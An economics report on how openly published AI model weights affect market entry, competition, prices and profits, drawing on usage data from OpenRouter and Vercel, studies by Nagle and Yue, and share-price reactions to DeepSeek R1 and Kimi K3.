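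Many of these derivatives are the same model in a different file format. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of that report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Volunteers and other outsiders made all but 54 of them. If the derivative count includes these conversions, they make up nearly a fifth of it. They let more people use Qwen but don't give buyers another supplier to choose from.

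Other derivatives are student projects, failed experiments or successive drafts by the same person. Even a good one is not a business until somebody finds hardware to run it on, answers customers' questions and keeps it up to date. A company may also fine-tune Qwen on its own documents for internal use, which can take a sale from a closed developer without adding a competitor to the market.

The count also leaves out some competitors. Cursor sells its Kimi derivative, Composer 2, inside its own programming tool, so a search of public uploads to Hugging Face wouldn't find it. Makers of the most commercially important derivatives may have the most reason to keep the weights private.

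The number of models built on Qwen is uncertain. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 models if it included everything tagged "Qwen". In August, a day after Hugging Face published a count of 151,448, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. All these counts support the conclusion that people build on Qwen a great deal, but none of them measures entry into the market.

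### How a free model discourages new training

The same release that helps a company to adapt a model can make it pointless for another company to train one. Suppose a customer can get a free model from a host at price h, and would pay an extra d for the better results of a new model. The most that the new model's developer can charge is

p = h + d

If competition among hosts has brought h down to the cost of running the model, and the new model costs the same to run, only d is left to pay for training. With d at $1 per million tokens, recovering $170 million, the estimated computing cost of Llama 3.1 405B, would take 170 trillion tokens. OpenRouter handled a little over 100 trillion in 2025. The developer of a closed model that is no better than the free one can still charge more for trust, support or convenience, and that extra charge is also part of d. But providing these things costs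 the developer money too.

A free model could make a newcomer that is unsure of demand either more or less likely to train its own model. In the illustrative figures used earlier, training costs $170 million, adapting a free model costs $10 million, and an adapted product earns $80 million if customers exist, which has a probability of one half. Without a free model, the newcomer trains only if success is worth at least $340 million, since 0.5 × 340 = 170. With one, it can adapt first and learn whether there are customers. If there are, training is worthwhile only if success is worth more than $250 million, because it must cover the $170 million training cost and the $80 million the adapted product would have earned. The free model therefore lowers the value at which training is worthwhile, but it also reduces what success is worth.

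A developer that already has customers doesn't need the experiment. Without a free model, it trains its own if the result is worth more than $170 million. With a free model, it could earn 80 − 10 = $70 million by adapting that model, so it trains its own only if the result is worth more than $240 million. The free model also makes success less valuable. On these assumptions, free models should most discourage companies that already train models but are not clearly ahead of the free ones.

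### 01.AI's retreat from training

The best-documented case is 01.AI, which Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded in March 2023 to train large models. TechNode (2025) ranked it among China's six leading AI start-ups, with Zhipu, Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. In January 2025, Lee announced that 01.AI would stop training trillion-parameter models and concentrate on smaller, faster ones that could make money. He then told the *South China Morning Post* that the company had to embrace DeepSeek "as our primary bet", and The Decoder reported that it now relied entirely on DeepSeek's models. According to The News International, Lee also said that investing in proprietary models had become "courageous" for start-ups facing rich technology companies and fast-improving open alternatives.

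The dates make this a less clear case of deterrence than it looks. In October 2024, before DeepSeek released either of its breakthrough models, Lee told TMTPost (2024) that high costs might leave fewer and fewer companies training large models from scratch. By 7 January 2025, when Lee gave the interview in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, staff who trained 01.AI's largest models had already moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek had released V3 less than two weeks earlier and didn't release R1 until 20 January. A reorganisation of that size was probably under way before V3 came out.

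Lee's later explanation is mostly about money. In *对话李开复*, an interview with 宋 (2026), Lee called large-model training a war of resources that would end with a few winners, and said 01.AI had asked how much it would need to raise to come first and how likely it was to succeed. After 01.AI decided not to compete, DeepSeek's models gave it something to sell. They probably made its retreat faster and more complete, but there is little evidence that they started it.

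01.AI stayed in the market by becoming an application maker. According to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, the company fine-tunes open-weight models and combines them with data software for large organisations. 宋 reported orders of about 500 million yuan in 2025 and contracts worth 1.5 billion in 2026. In October, TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026) reported new state-backed funding.

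### Companies that trained anyway

Moonshot and Zhipu were in 01.AI's position but reacted differently. They kept training their own models despite DeepSeek's free ones, and by 2026 they were publishing some of the strongest open-weight models in the world. One difference may be capital, since 宋 describes 01.AI as the only one of the six start-ups that didn't raise money frequently and stayed out of the most expensive training. If so, DeepSeek's release mattered less than whether a company could afford to keep training its own models.

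Investors have continued to fund training, even by companies that give their models away. In October 2026, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion from backers including Tencent, according to reports summarised in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). The same month, The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* described three big companies from other parts of Chinese technology that had begun developing language models from scratch. They appear to be the games company miHoyo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, since the article compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

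The American start-up Thinking Machines first built its fine-tuning service, Tinker, entirely on other developers' open-weight models. By autumn 2026 it had its own model, Inkling-2-Mini, which gained likes on Hugging Face faster than any earlier Western model, according to 凤凰网. This sequence is consistent with a plan to test the market with free models before making its own, but doesn't prove that the company had one. Governments have also paid for entry. South Korea chose five groups, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to produce competitive domestic models, because even a very good free Chinese model wouldn't meet its need for a domestic one.

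These cases rule out the strongest version of the deterrence argument, that nobody will pay to train a model when good ones are free. They are weaker evidence on whether free models deter start-ups that want to train a closed model and rely on fees for income. Xiaomi and Meituan have other businesses to support their training, South Korea's groups have government support, and most of the other newcomers publish their weights. The number of closed developers stayed at ten through most of 2025, which is consistent with free models having made this kind of start-up unattractive.

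Companies that trained a model are also easier to find than companies that considered it and decided not to. Hugging Face's summer report may contain evidence of the second group. According to The AI Wire's summary, the report found that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models. Without those models, some of the developers might have trained their own, and others would have produced nothing.

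### How much of this entry comes from open release?

Hosts depend most directly on open release. Together AI, Groq and similar specialists sell almost nothing but open-weight models, and without them they would need contracts with closed developers or a different business. But demand determines how many hosts can survive. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud handled more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its whole previous history, and that Together AI and Fireworks had each passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. Activant is an investment firm and so has an interest in reporting strong growth, but growth near that scale would have drawn in new hosts even if free models had stopped improving.

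For application makers, the evidence is thinner and the case for open release is weaker. Nobody has a good count of these firms. The journal version of the Demirer study, quoted in the German newsletter *KI ist anders*, describes a large group of start-ups with billions of dollars in venture capital. It also says that a firm adopting a language model needs only "an API key and a few lines of code", which is as true of closed models as of open ones. Free weights lower application makers' costs and let them avoid depending on one supplier. This must help some of them survive, but many could have started without free weights.

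Growth in demand didn't depend on open models either. When Google launched Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1, both closed, Demirer and colleagues saw total use rise without a visible drop in use of other popular models. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its users came almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These comparisons cover only twenty days on either side of each launch and have no control group, so the changes could be coincidental. Still, they suggest that cheap or free access can bring in new customers whether or not anyone can download the weights.

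Developers that adapt a published model owe their entry to open release by definition. For those that train from scratch, open release supplies methods and lets them test the market, but it also reduces the reward for entering. The available data don't separate these effects from those of the surge in investment since 2023. The number of closed developers has stayed flat, which is the closest available measure of deterrence, but the rising cost of training a model good enough to sell would explain it about as well.

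## Do public models reduce the market share of the leading companies?

When Nagle and Yue compared open-weight and closed models on OpenRouter in 2025, dozens of sellers had entered the market, but most customers still bought from the same few. By late 2026, open-weight models processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter, while closed models still accounted for most of the spending.

### Closed models' lead in 2025

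Nagle and Yue collected each model's daily use and prices from May to September 2025, along with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis and ratings from LMArena's blind user votes. They estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by the lowest price any host charged. On average, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million and Google's $831,000. DeepSeek, the highest-earning open-weight developer, brought in $76,000.

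Open-weight models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones when prices were weighted by use, but they averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Demirer and colleagues similarly found that open-weight models were 90% cheaper than closed models of equal measured intelligence.

Nagle and Yue then checked whether prices and scores could explain why customers used open-weight models so little. They fitted this equation to July's data:

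log(tokens) = β₁ log(price) + β₂ × benchmark scores + β₃ × openness + error

Nagle and Yue's estimates of β₃ ranged from −1.0 to −2.1. The equation predicts the logarithm of a model's use, so public weights multiply predicted use by e^β₃. Open-weight models therefore had 63% to 88% less use than closed models with the same price and benchmark scores. When they allowed the effect of benchmark scores to differ between open and closed models, the estimates stayed negative but were no longer statistically significant. They present the result as a correlation, since brand, reliability and many other factors could explain it.

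### How Nagle and Yue reached $24.8 billion

For each week from June to August 2025, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that some open-weight model beat on both price and benchmark score. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% on GPQA and cost $2.00 per million tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% and cost $0.18, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue then calculated what customers would have paid if all use of such closed models had moved to the open alternatives. Across four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the replacement, spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%.

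They then needed the size of the whole market. The investment firm Menlo Ventures had put it at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, after surveying technical leaders at 150 companies. Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth and arrived at $35.1 billion for the full year, so the forgone savings were

0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

The $35.1 billion market estimate assumes that customers spent about three times as much in the second half of the year as in the first. Doubling the first-half figure instead would reduce the estimated savings to about $12 billion. Nagle and Yue's two alternative estimates of the market were larger, and the highest would put the savings at up to $48.3 billion.

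Whether the replacement models were better matters more than the size of the market. A model with a higher price and lower benchmark scores may still hallucinate less, write in a style customers prefer or handle unfamiliar work better. Claude Opus 5.5 easily beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private engineering tasks, even though Claude's public score was lower. The simulation also uses one benchmark at a time, so it can move a programmer's work to a model that is better only at science questions.

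A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower cost per task, because some models use more tokens than others. Taboga notes that Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's tests, while the median model produced about 63 million. A customer who switched to a model that uses so many tokens would save much less than they'd expect from the listed prices.

Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't measure everything customers care about. They treat the $24.8 billion as the value customers implicitly place on factors other than price and benchmark scores. Those factors may include habit and misinformation as well as unmeasured quality. The full amount would be waste only if the unmeasured advantages were worth nothing.

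They also estimated that users of open-weight models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the whole market if those models hadn't existed. The figure is small because relatively few people used open-weight models, and many of those who did could have moved to cheap closed ones such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. The availability of cheap closed models also means that customers could have made some of the $24.8 billion in savings by switching from one closed model to another.

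### The shift in 2026

Taboga tracked the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter. They handled 64% of tokens in a week of January 2025 and 62% a year later, but only 23% in the week of 20 July 2026. Weekly use of these models still grew nearly fortyfold over the eighteen months, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens, because total use grew more than a hundredfold.

The remaining 77% in July included other companies' closed models as well as open-weight ones. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models' 22% share that November week was still about 55 trillion tokens, roughly seven times OpenRouter's total for a week in January.

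OpenRouter explains the shift mainly by the growth of agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. In January and February, only a few developers had models that did this well. Open-weight models became good enough later in the year, and heavy users of agents moved to them. If that is right, many customers who passed over open-weight models in 2025 had a good reason that the benchmarks didn't measure, and the $24.8 billion overstates their mistake.

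A falling share can mean lost business or just slower growth than the market's. Data from AI Gateway, a routing service run by the web application host Vercel, show both. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), total tokens grew by 59% in July 2026, while Google's share fell from 24.0% to 10.7%. If the June total is 100, Google's use fell from 24 to 17 (0.107 × 159), a drop of about 29%. Anthropic's share fell by two points to 29.8%, but by the same calculation its use grew by about half.

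Most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek, largely in personal assistants and other consumer-facing work. This is fairly direct evidence that an open-weight developer can take business from a leading company. Taboga also mentions the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### Tokens and money

Open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel has risen much more slowly than their share of tokens. The August figures below come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

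| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

By mid-October the token share had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). These figures probably understate open-weight use slightly, because Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, so the spending shares don't reflect any discounts large customers negotiate.

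The difference between the two columns is mostly arithmetic. Let q be the open-weight share of tokens, and suppose the average closed token costs k times as much as the average open-weight one. The open-weight share of spending is then

q / (q + k(1 − q))

Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models had 20% of tokens but only 4% of spending, which is consistent with their finding that closed models cost six times as much per token. At the same price ratio, a 78% token share would bring in 37% of spending. But OpenRouter reports that closed models still took nearly three-quarters of spending in late 2026, which implies a price ratio of about ten if open-weight models had 78% of tokens. At that ratio, open-weight models would need 91% of tokens to take half of spending.

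Agents help explain why the ratio is so high. At each step an agent usually resends the model all the earlier instructions, files and results, so the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Hosts can cache (store) text that the model has already processed and charge much less when it is sent again. On OpenRouter, an ordinary input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one. Token share is therefore a poor measure of how much work a model does. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 54% of spending and 21% of requests.

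The market also looks more concentrated when measured by spending than by tokens. On Vercel in July, Anthropic had 30% of tokens and 65% of spending. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index sums the squares of firms' market shares, so Anthropic added 900 points to the index by tokens and 4,225 by spending. DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, with about 25%, 13% and 11% of tokens, bring the token index to a little over 1,800, and the smaller developers could add perhaps 200 more. A total of 2,000 is equivalent to five equal-sized firms. By spending, Anthropic's share alone makes the market equivalent to fewer than two and a half firms.

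The lead in spending has also lasted longer than the lead in tokens. Google had nearly 40% of Vercel's tokens in April, which contributed about 1,600 to the token index, but its contribution fell to about 120 in July. Anthropic has taken more than 60% of spending in every month Vercel has measured.

Interconnects (2026) argued early in the year that people who rely on coding agents would always pay for the best closed model, because the gain in their output is obvious. Vercel's coding figures for July fit this well. DeepSeek's models processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. But the four largest closed developers' share of all spending dropped to 89% in July, after seven months at 93% or higher. DeepSeek's share of spending hardly changed. More than 90% of the open-weight gain came from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost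 more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. So far, open-weight models have taken significant revenue from closed ones only where they were good enough for customers to pay substantial prices for them.

### Why hosts of the same model undercut one another

Suppose three hosts run the same open-weight model, at costs of $0.20, $0.25 and $0.40 per million tokens. If customers care only about price, the cheapest host can win all of them by charging just under $0.25, because neither rival can match that without losing money. If the second host buys better chips and cuts its cost to $0.21, the price falls to just under $0.21. Each improvement by a close rival pushes the price nearer to the cheapest host's cost. In practice, hosts differ in speed and reliability, which lets some charge more.

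A closed model's developer doesn't face price pressure from other sellers of its own model. In September 2025, 16 hosts competed to sell DeepSeek V3 on OpenRouter, but only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Customers could buy Claude Sonnet 4 through five channels, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The number of hosts accounts for only about 5% of the variation in log prices. Part of the correlation may also arise because small models are cheap to run, so more hosts can offer them. The large gap between open-weight and closed prices is stronger evidence that competition among hosts lowers prices, although some of that gap must reflect differences in the models.

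Open-weight models aren't always cheap. Taboga's price comparisons include these list prices per million tokens:

| Model | Period | Weights | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Open | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | January 2025 | Closed | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | Closed | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 |
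| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 |

R1 cost less than a twentieth as much as o1-preview. Kimi K3 cost as much per token as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had eighteen months earlier, and more than the closed Grok 4.5. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $5,631 with Fable 5 and $640 with Grok 4.5.

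### Have closed models' prices responded?

The average price per million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell 84%, from $0.88 in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. According to OpenRouter's breakdown, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), caching accounted for 33% of the fall, customers' moves to cheaper open-weight models for 28%, and the growing proportion of input tokens for 16%. All three could lower the average price without any closed developer cutting its prices.

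Vercel's July data are a clearer example. The average price fell by 13.6%, but it would have stayed about level if customers had kept using the same mix of models as in June. Anthropic's tokens went from costing 3.4 times as much as other companies' tokens, on average, to 4.4 times as much. Kitson (2026) reported that the overall average price fell by another 23.2% in August. In 2025, Nagle and Yue also saw little change in prices within each family of models.

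Closed developers have responded more by offering cheaper models than by cutting the price of existing ones. The average price of an OpenAI token on Vercel fell in July to 58% of its June level, because GPT-5-Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, accounted for 85% of the growth in use of the company's models. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost about two-thirds of Vercel's average token price, while GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth and DeepSeek's V4 Flash a sixteenth.

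The evidence that open-weight models lower prices is mixed for top-end models. GPT-5.6 Sol's input price was a third of o1-preview's and its output price was half, but better chips and competition among closed developers could explain that. The analyst Nick Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price" and describes them as a cap on what closed developers can charge (*Patience on AI*, 2026). This is plausible for routine work, where customers can easily switch. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's widening premium, although nobody knows what Anthropic would have charged without Kimi K3 and its rivals.

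### Beyond the routing platforms

People usually choose a routing service because they want to compare models or switch between them easily. On Vercel, switching takes one line of code. Nagle and Yue therefore think OpenRouter's data probably overstate the use of open-weight models, even though they omit private use.

Other samples give very different results. In September 2025 Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, put OpenAI's share at 55%, Google's at 13% and Anthropic's at 7%. On OpenRouter in the same month, Anthropic's weekly revenue was more than seven times OpenAI's. In March 2026 the most common model in the requests monitored for Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) was still GPT-4o, then nearly two years old. On Vercel, by contrast, 81% of tokens in July went to models the service hadn't offered six months earlier.

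Large companies often buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider. In a survey by the investment firm a16z, 78% of technology chiefs at large companies said they used OpenAI's models in production, and 44% said they used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of spending. The survey predates most of the 2026 shift, which is a more important limitation than a16z's investment in OpenRouter.

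Some larger customers have begun to use open-weight models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production in June. Open-weight models processed 29% of Vercel's tokens that month, so a fairly small group of heavy users probably accounted for much of that volume.

Data from the corporate-spending platform Ramp cover American businesses more broadly. Fortune (2026) reported that the effective price these businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September, and that frontier models' share of their use fell from 53% in early August to 45%. This suggests that the move to cheaper models isn't confined to routing platforms, although cheaper models can also be closed. Ramp also found that the top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of OpenAI's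 and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and that this group cut its spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. The decisions of these few customers may barely show up in data from OpenRouter or Vercel.

Market shares based on access sold by the token have a large omission: they leave out consumer chatbots, which people use through an app, often on a monthly subscription. One of Nagle and Yue's estimates of the market assumes that only 20% of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2025 came from selling model access by the token. If so, OpenAI could have lost all of that business and still kept most of its revenue.

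### A few developers dominate open-weight use

Seven Chinese companies handled 83% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, according to 凤凰网科技. Figures for individual models suggest that one company dominates that share. Chu (2026) reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens in the week of 5 October. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came second with 12.2 trillion. If open-weight models had about 70% of all tokens that week, V4.1 Flash alone had about a third of open-weight use. In late November, DeepSeek models held the top two places for the fifth week running, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

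Open-weight use is even more concentrated in Vercel's July figures. DeepSeek accounted for about 25 percentage points of open-weight models' 36% share of tokens, or nearly 70% of open-weight tokens. In an index covering only open-weight developers, that share would contribute about 4,800 points, more than the 4,225 Anthropic contributes to the index of all spending. Vercel's narrow definition of open-weight use exaggerates this concentration somewhat.

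DeepSeek's lead gives it less power over prices than Anthropic has, because other hosts can sell the same models. The lead may also be less secure, because DeepSeek had less than 1% of Vercel's tokens in April, and customers who switched to it that easily can switch again.

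## Who gains and who loses profits when a capable model is free?

Who gains from a free model depends on what is still scarce after its release. Suppose a task costs $3 in computing time and customers would pay up to $10 for the result. A developer with the only model that can do it might charge $8, leaving $5 towards training costs and profit. If somebody publishes an equally good model and many hosts run it, competition pushes the price towards $3 and customers keep the $5. But if only two or three companies have enough chips to run the model, they may hold the price near $8 and keep the $5 themselves, even though they didn't pay to train the model.

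Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj used this kind of reasoning to make a forecast in *Old Moats for New Models* in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. They applied the economist David Teece's 1986 framework, in which an innovator's profit depends on whether it can stop rivals from using its knowledge (appropriability) and on who controls the complementary assets. These assets are whatever else a firm needs to turn the innovation into something customers will pay for.

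AI developers probably can't keep their knowledge to themselves for long. Patents offer little protection, partly because Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most language models, in a freely available paper in 2017. Secrecy works better, since people learn much of the skill of training a model on the job, but employees change jobs and weights can leak. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked onto public forums in March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access. LLaMA and its direct descendants were the basis for 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced by the end of that year.

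Even so, customers kept adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues argue that sharing knowledge is often not enough to make a market competitive. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, for example, still dominate synthetic insulin more than twenty years after the formulation patents expired, because of their brands and distribution. For AI, Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets: computing power for training, the capacity to run models for customers, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and user feedback. They expect large technology companies to control most of these and to confine newcomers mainly to applications.

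The forecast has held up better on concentration than on who would lead. Most spending still goes to a few closed developers, above all Anthropic. But Anthropic is a young company, though Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, have invested in it. Azoulay and colleagues also thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant such as Meta, but the much smaller DeepSeek and Moonshot have since published many of the strongest ones. They did acknowledge that the decisive assets might be ones nobody had yet identified, which new companies could come to own.

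### What a download leaves out

Taboga similarly argues that customers buy a working service, and that the weights are only one part of it. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex also needs software that assembles the prompt, calls the model repeatedly, runs its commands and recovers from errors. This software also connects to a company's code and controls what the model may change there. Taboga attributes much of these products' quality to it. Some of the software around a model is easy to get, though. Hosts can run Kimi K3 with free programs, including one from vLLM (2026), which describes working with Moonshot on successive Kimi models since 2024.

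A model also has no information about events after its training ended, so to answer a question about today's share price or a regulation amended last week, the service has to find the relevant text and include it in the prompt. Google can use its own index of the web, while a host that downloads K3 must build a search system or pay for one. Whoever runs the service can also collect users' questions and corrections, which are useful for training the next model. A developer whose model runs on other companies' computers may never see them.

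Limited serving capacity stopped Moonshot from taking on new consumer subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Requests in the first 48 hours brought its computers close to their limit, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions on 19 July, the date given in Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026), and reserved its computers for existing subscribers.

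Moonshot was still the only seller then, because it didn't publish the weights until 27 July. That day, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, had predicted that publication would unlock "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Moonshot lost potential subscribers because of the shortage, and publishing the weights let other companies serve some of the demand and collect the revenue.

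The weights also come without a warranty, because Moonshot AI licenses K3 "as is". A bank or hospital usually needs a supplier that will document how it handles data and accept liability when something goes wrong. Buying through a familiar company may not provide this. Microsoft offers K3 on its Foundry platform through the host Fireworks AI, but under the terms in Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3*, customer data will leave Microsoft's systems and Foundry's data-residency documentation won't apply. Hosts can supply some of these assurances themselves. DeepInfra (2026), for example, offers K3 with a policy of retaining no customer data and has two common security certifications.

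The Foundry arrangement also shows the value of existing customers. TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Fireworks supplies the computing capacity, while Microsoft handles purchasing, user identities, billing and governance. Microsoft keeps its relationship with the customer even though it didn't train the model.

Existing customers are valuable to closed developers partly because switching is expensive. A company that leaves a closed model may lose its conversation history and have to reconfigure its coding agents, rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests. Suppose this costs $500,000. A company that would save $1.5 million a year by switching recovers the expense in four months. One that would save $150,000 a year needs more than three years, and better models will probably have appeared by then. Switching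 costs rise with company size, but if they rise more slowly than spending on AI, closed developers are most likely to lose their heaviest users first.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices give a rough indication of which companies investors expected to lose. Taboga compared price changes around the releases of two Chinese models, R1 and K3. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly after usage data and outside analyses had circulated, so Taboga measured one trading session, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. Prices reacted to K3 almost immediately, so that window runs from the close on 15 July 2026 to the close on 17 July, two sessions later.

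| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (pre-listing futures) | No data | −5.0% |
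| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-listing futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

The main American indices fell by almost the same amount after the release of R1 as after K3, but different companies lost the most. Nvidia did 14 percentage points worse than the Nasdaq 100 after R1 and only 1.5 points worse after K3. Zhipu and MiniMax, which compete directly with K3's developer, Moonshot, fell the most after K3.

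Taboga's explanation is that investors learned something different each time. DeepSeek reported very low training costs and sold R1 far below the price of OpenAI's comparable model. If other developers could do the same, the world might need fewer AI chips than investors had assumed. Moonshot made no comparable claim about K3 and priced it not far below the leading closed models. Investors learned instead that customers had another supplier, which mattered most to companies that sold similar models and little else, such as Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index before K3. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong models, but they have large businesses in other areas, and none of them lost more than 1.3%.

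The feared drop in chip demand hasn't happened so far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper tokens probably led people to use many more of them, although nobody knows how many chips companies would have bought without R1.

Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused the price changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Chip shares were already falling before K3, with losses across Chinese chip designers and their suppliers on 13 July (Jiang, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*). The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell 7% on 17 July despite a 77% jump in quarterly operating profit (Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*). Other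 news could have added to the falls or offset them, so the effect of a release could be smaller or larger than the falls suggest. Adjusting each share for its usual relationship with the market wouldn't solve this, because the other news arrived on the same days.

The figures for Zhipu and MiniMax need particular caution. Both companies listed in January 2026, and Zhipu's shares rose from HK$116.20 to a peak of HK$2,980 within six months, according to TMTPost's *不到半年，MiniMax与智谱身价差6000亿港元了*. Some early shareholders became free to sell in July. On the first day they could, MiniMax's shares fell 17.98%, slightly more than in the whole K3 window, according to Huxiu's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026). Neither company was listed when R1 came out, so the comparison can't show whether their shares would have fallen then too.

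Taboga's explanation does not easily account for Alphabet. The company has a search engine, a cloud business and billions of users, yet its shares fell further after K3 than Nvidia's did. The smaller falls for OpenAI and Anthropic are also weak evidence, because those prices come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin. K3's weights were also not yet public. Investors were reacting to a strong new competitor that had promised to publish them, so the episode provides little evidence about the effect of publication itself.

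### Fast growth with thin margins

Financial results also suggest that companies with little to sell besides models are in a weak position. Huxiu's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group that gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, were about 65% at Anthropic, 26% at Zhipu and 18% at MiniMax. Seven leading Chinese developers together had annualised model revenue of about $10.7 billion between March and August 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic had more than $100 billion.

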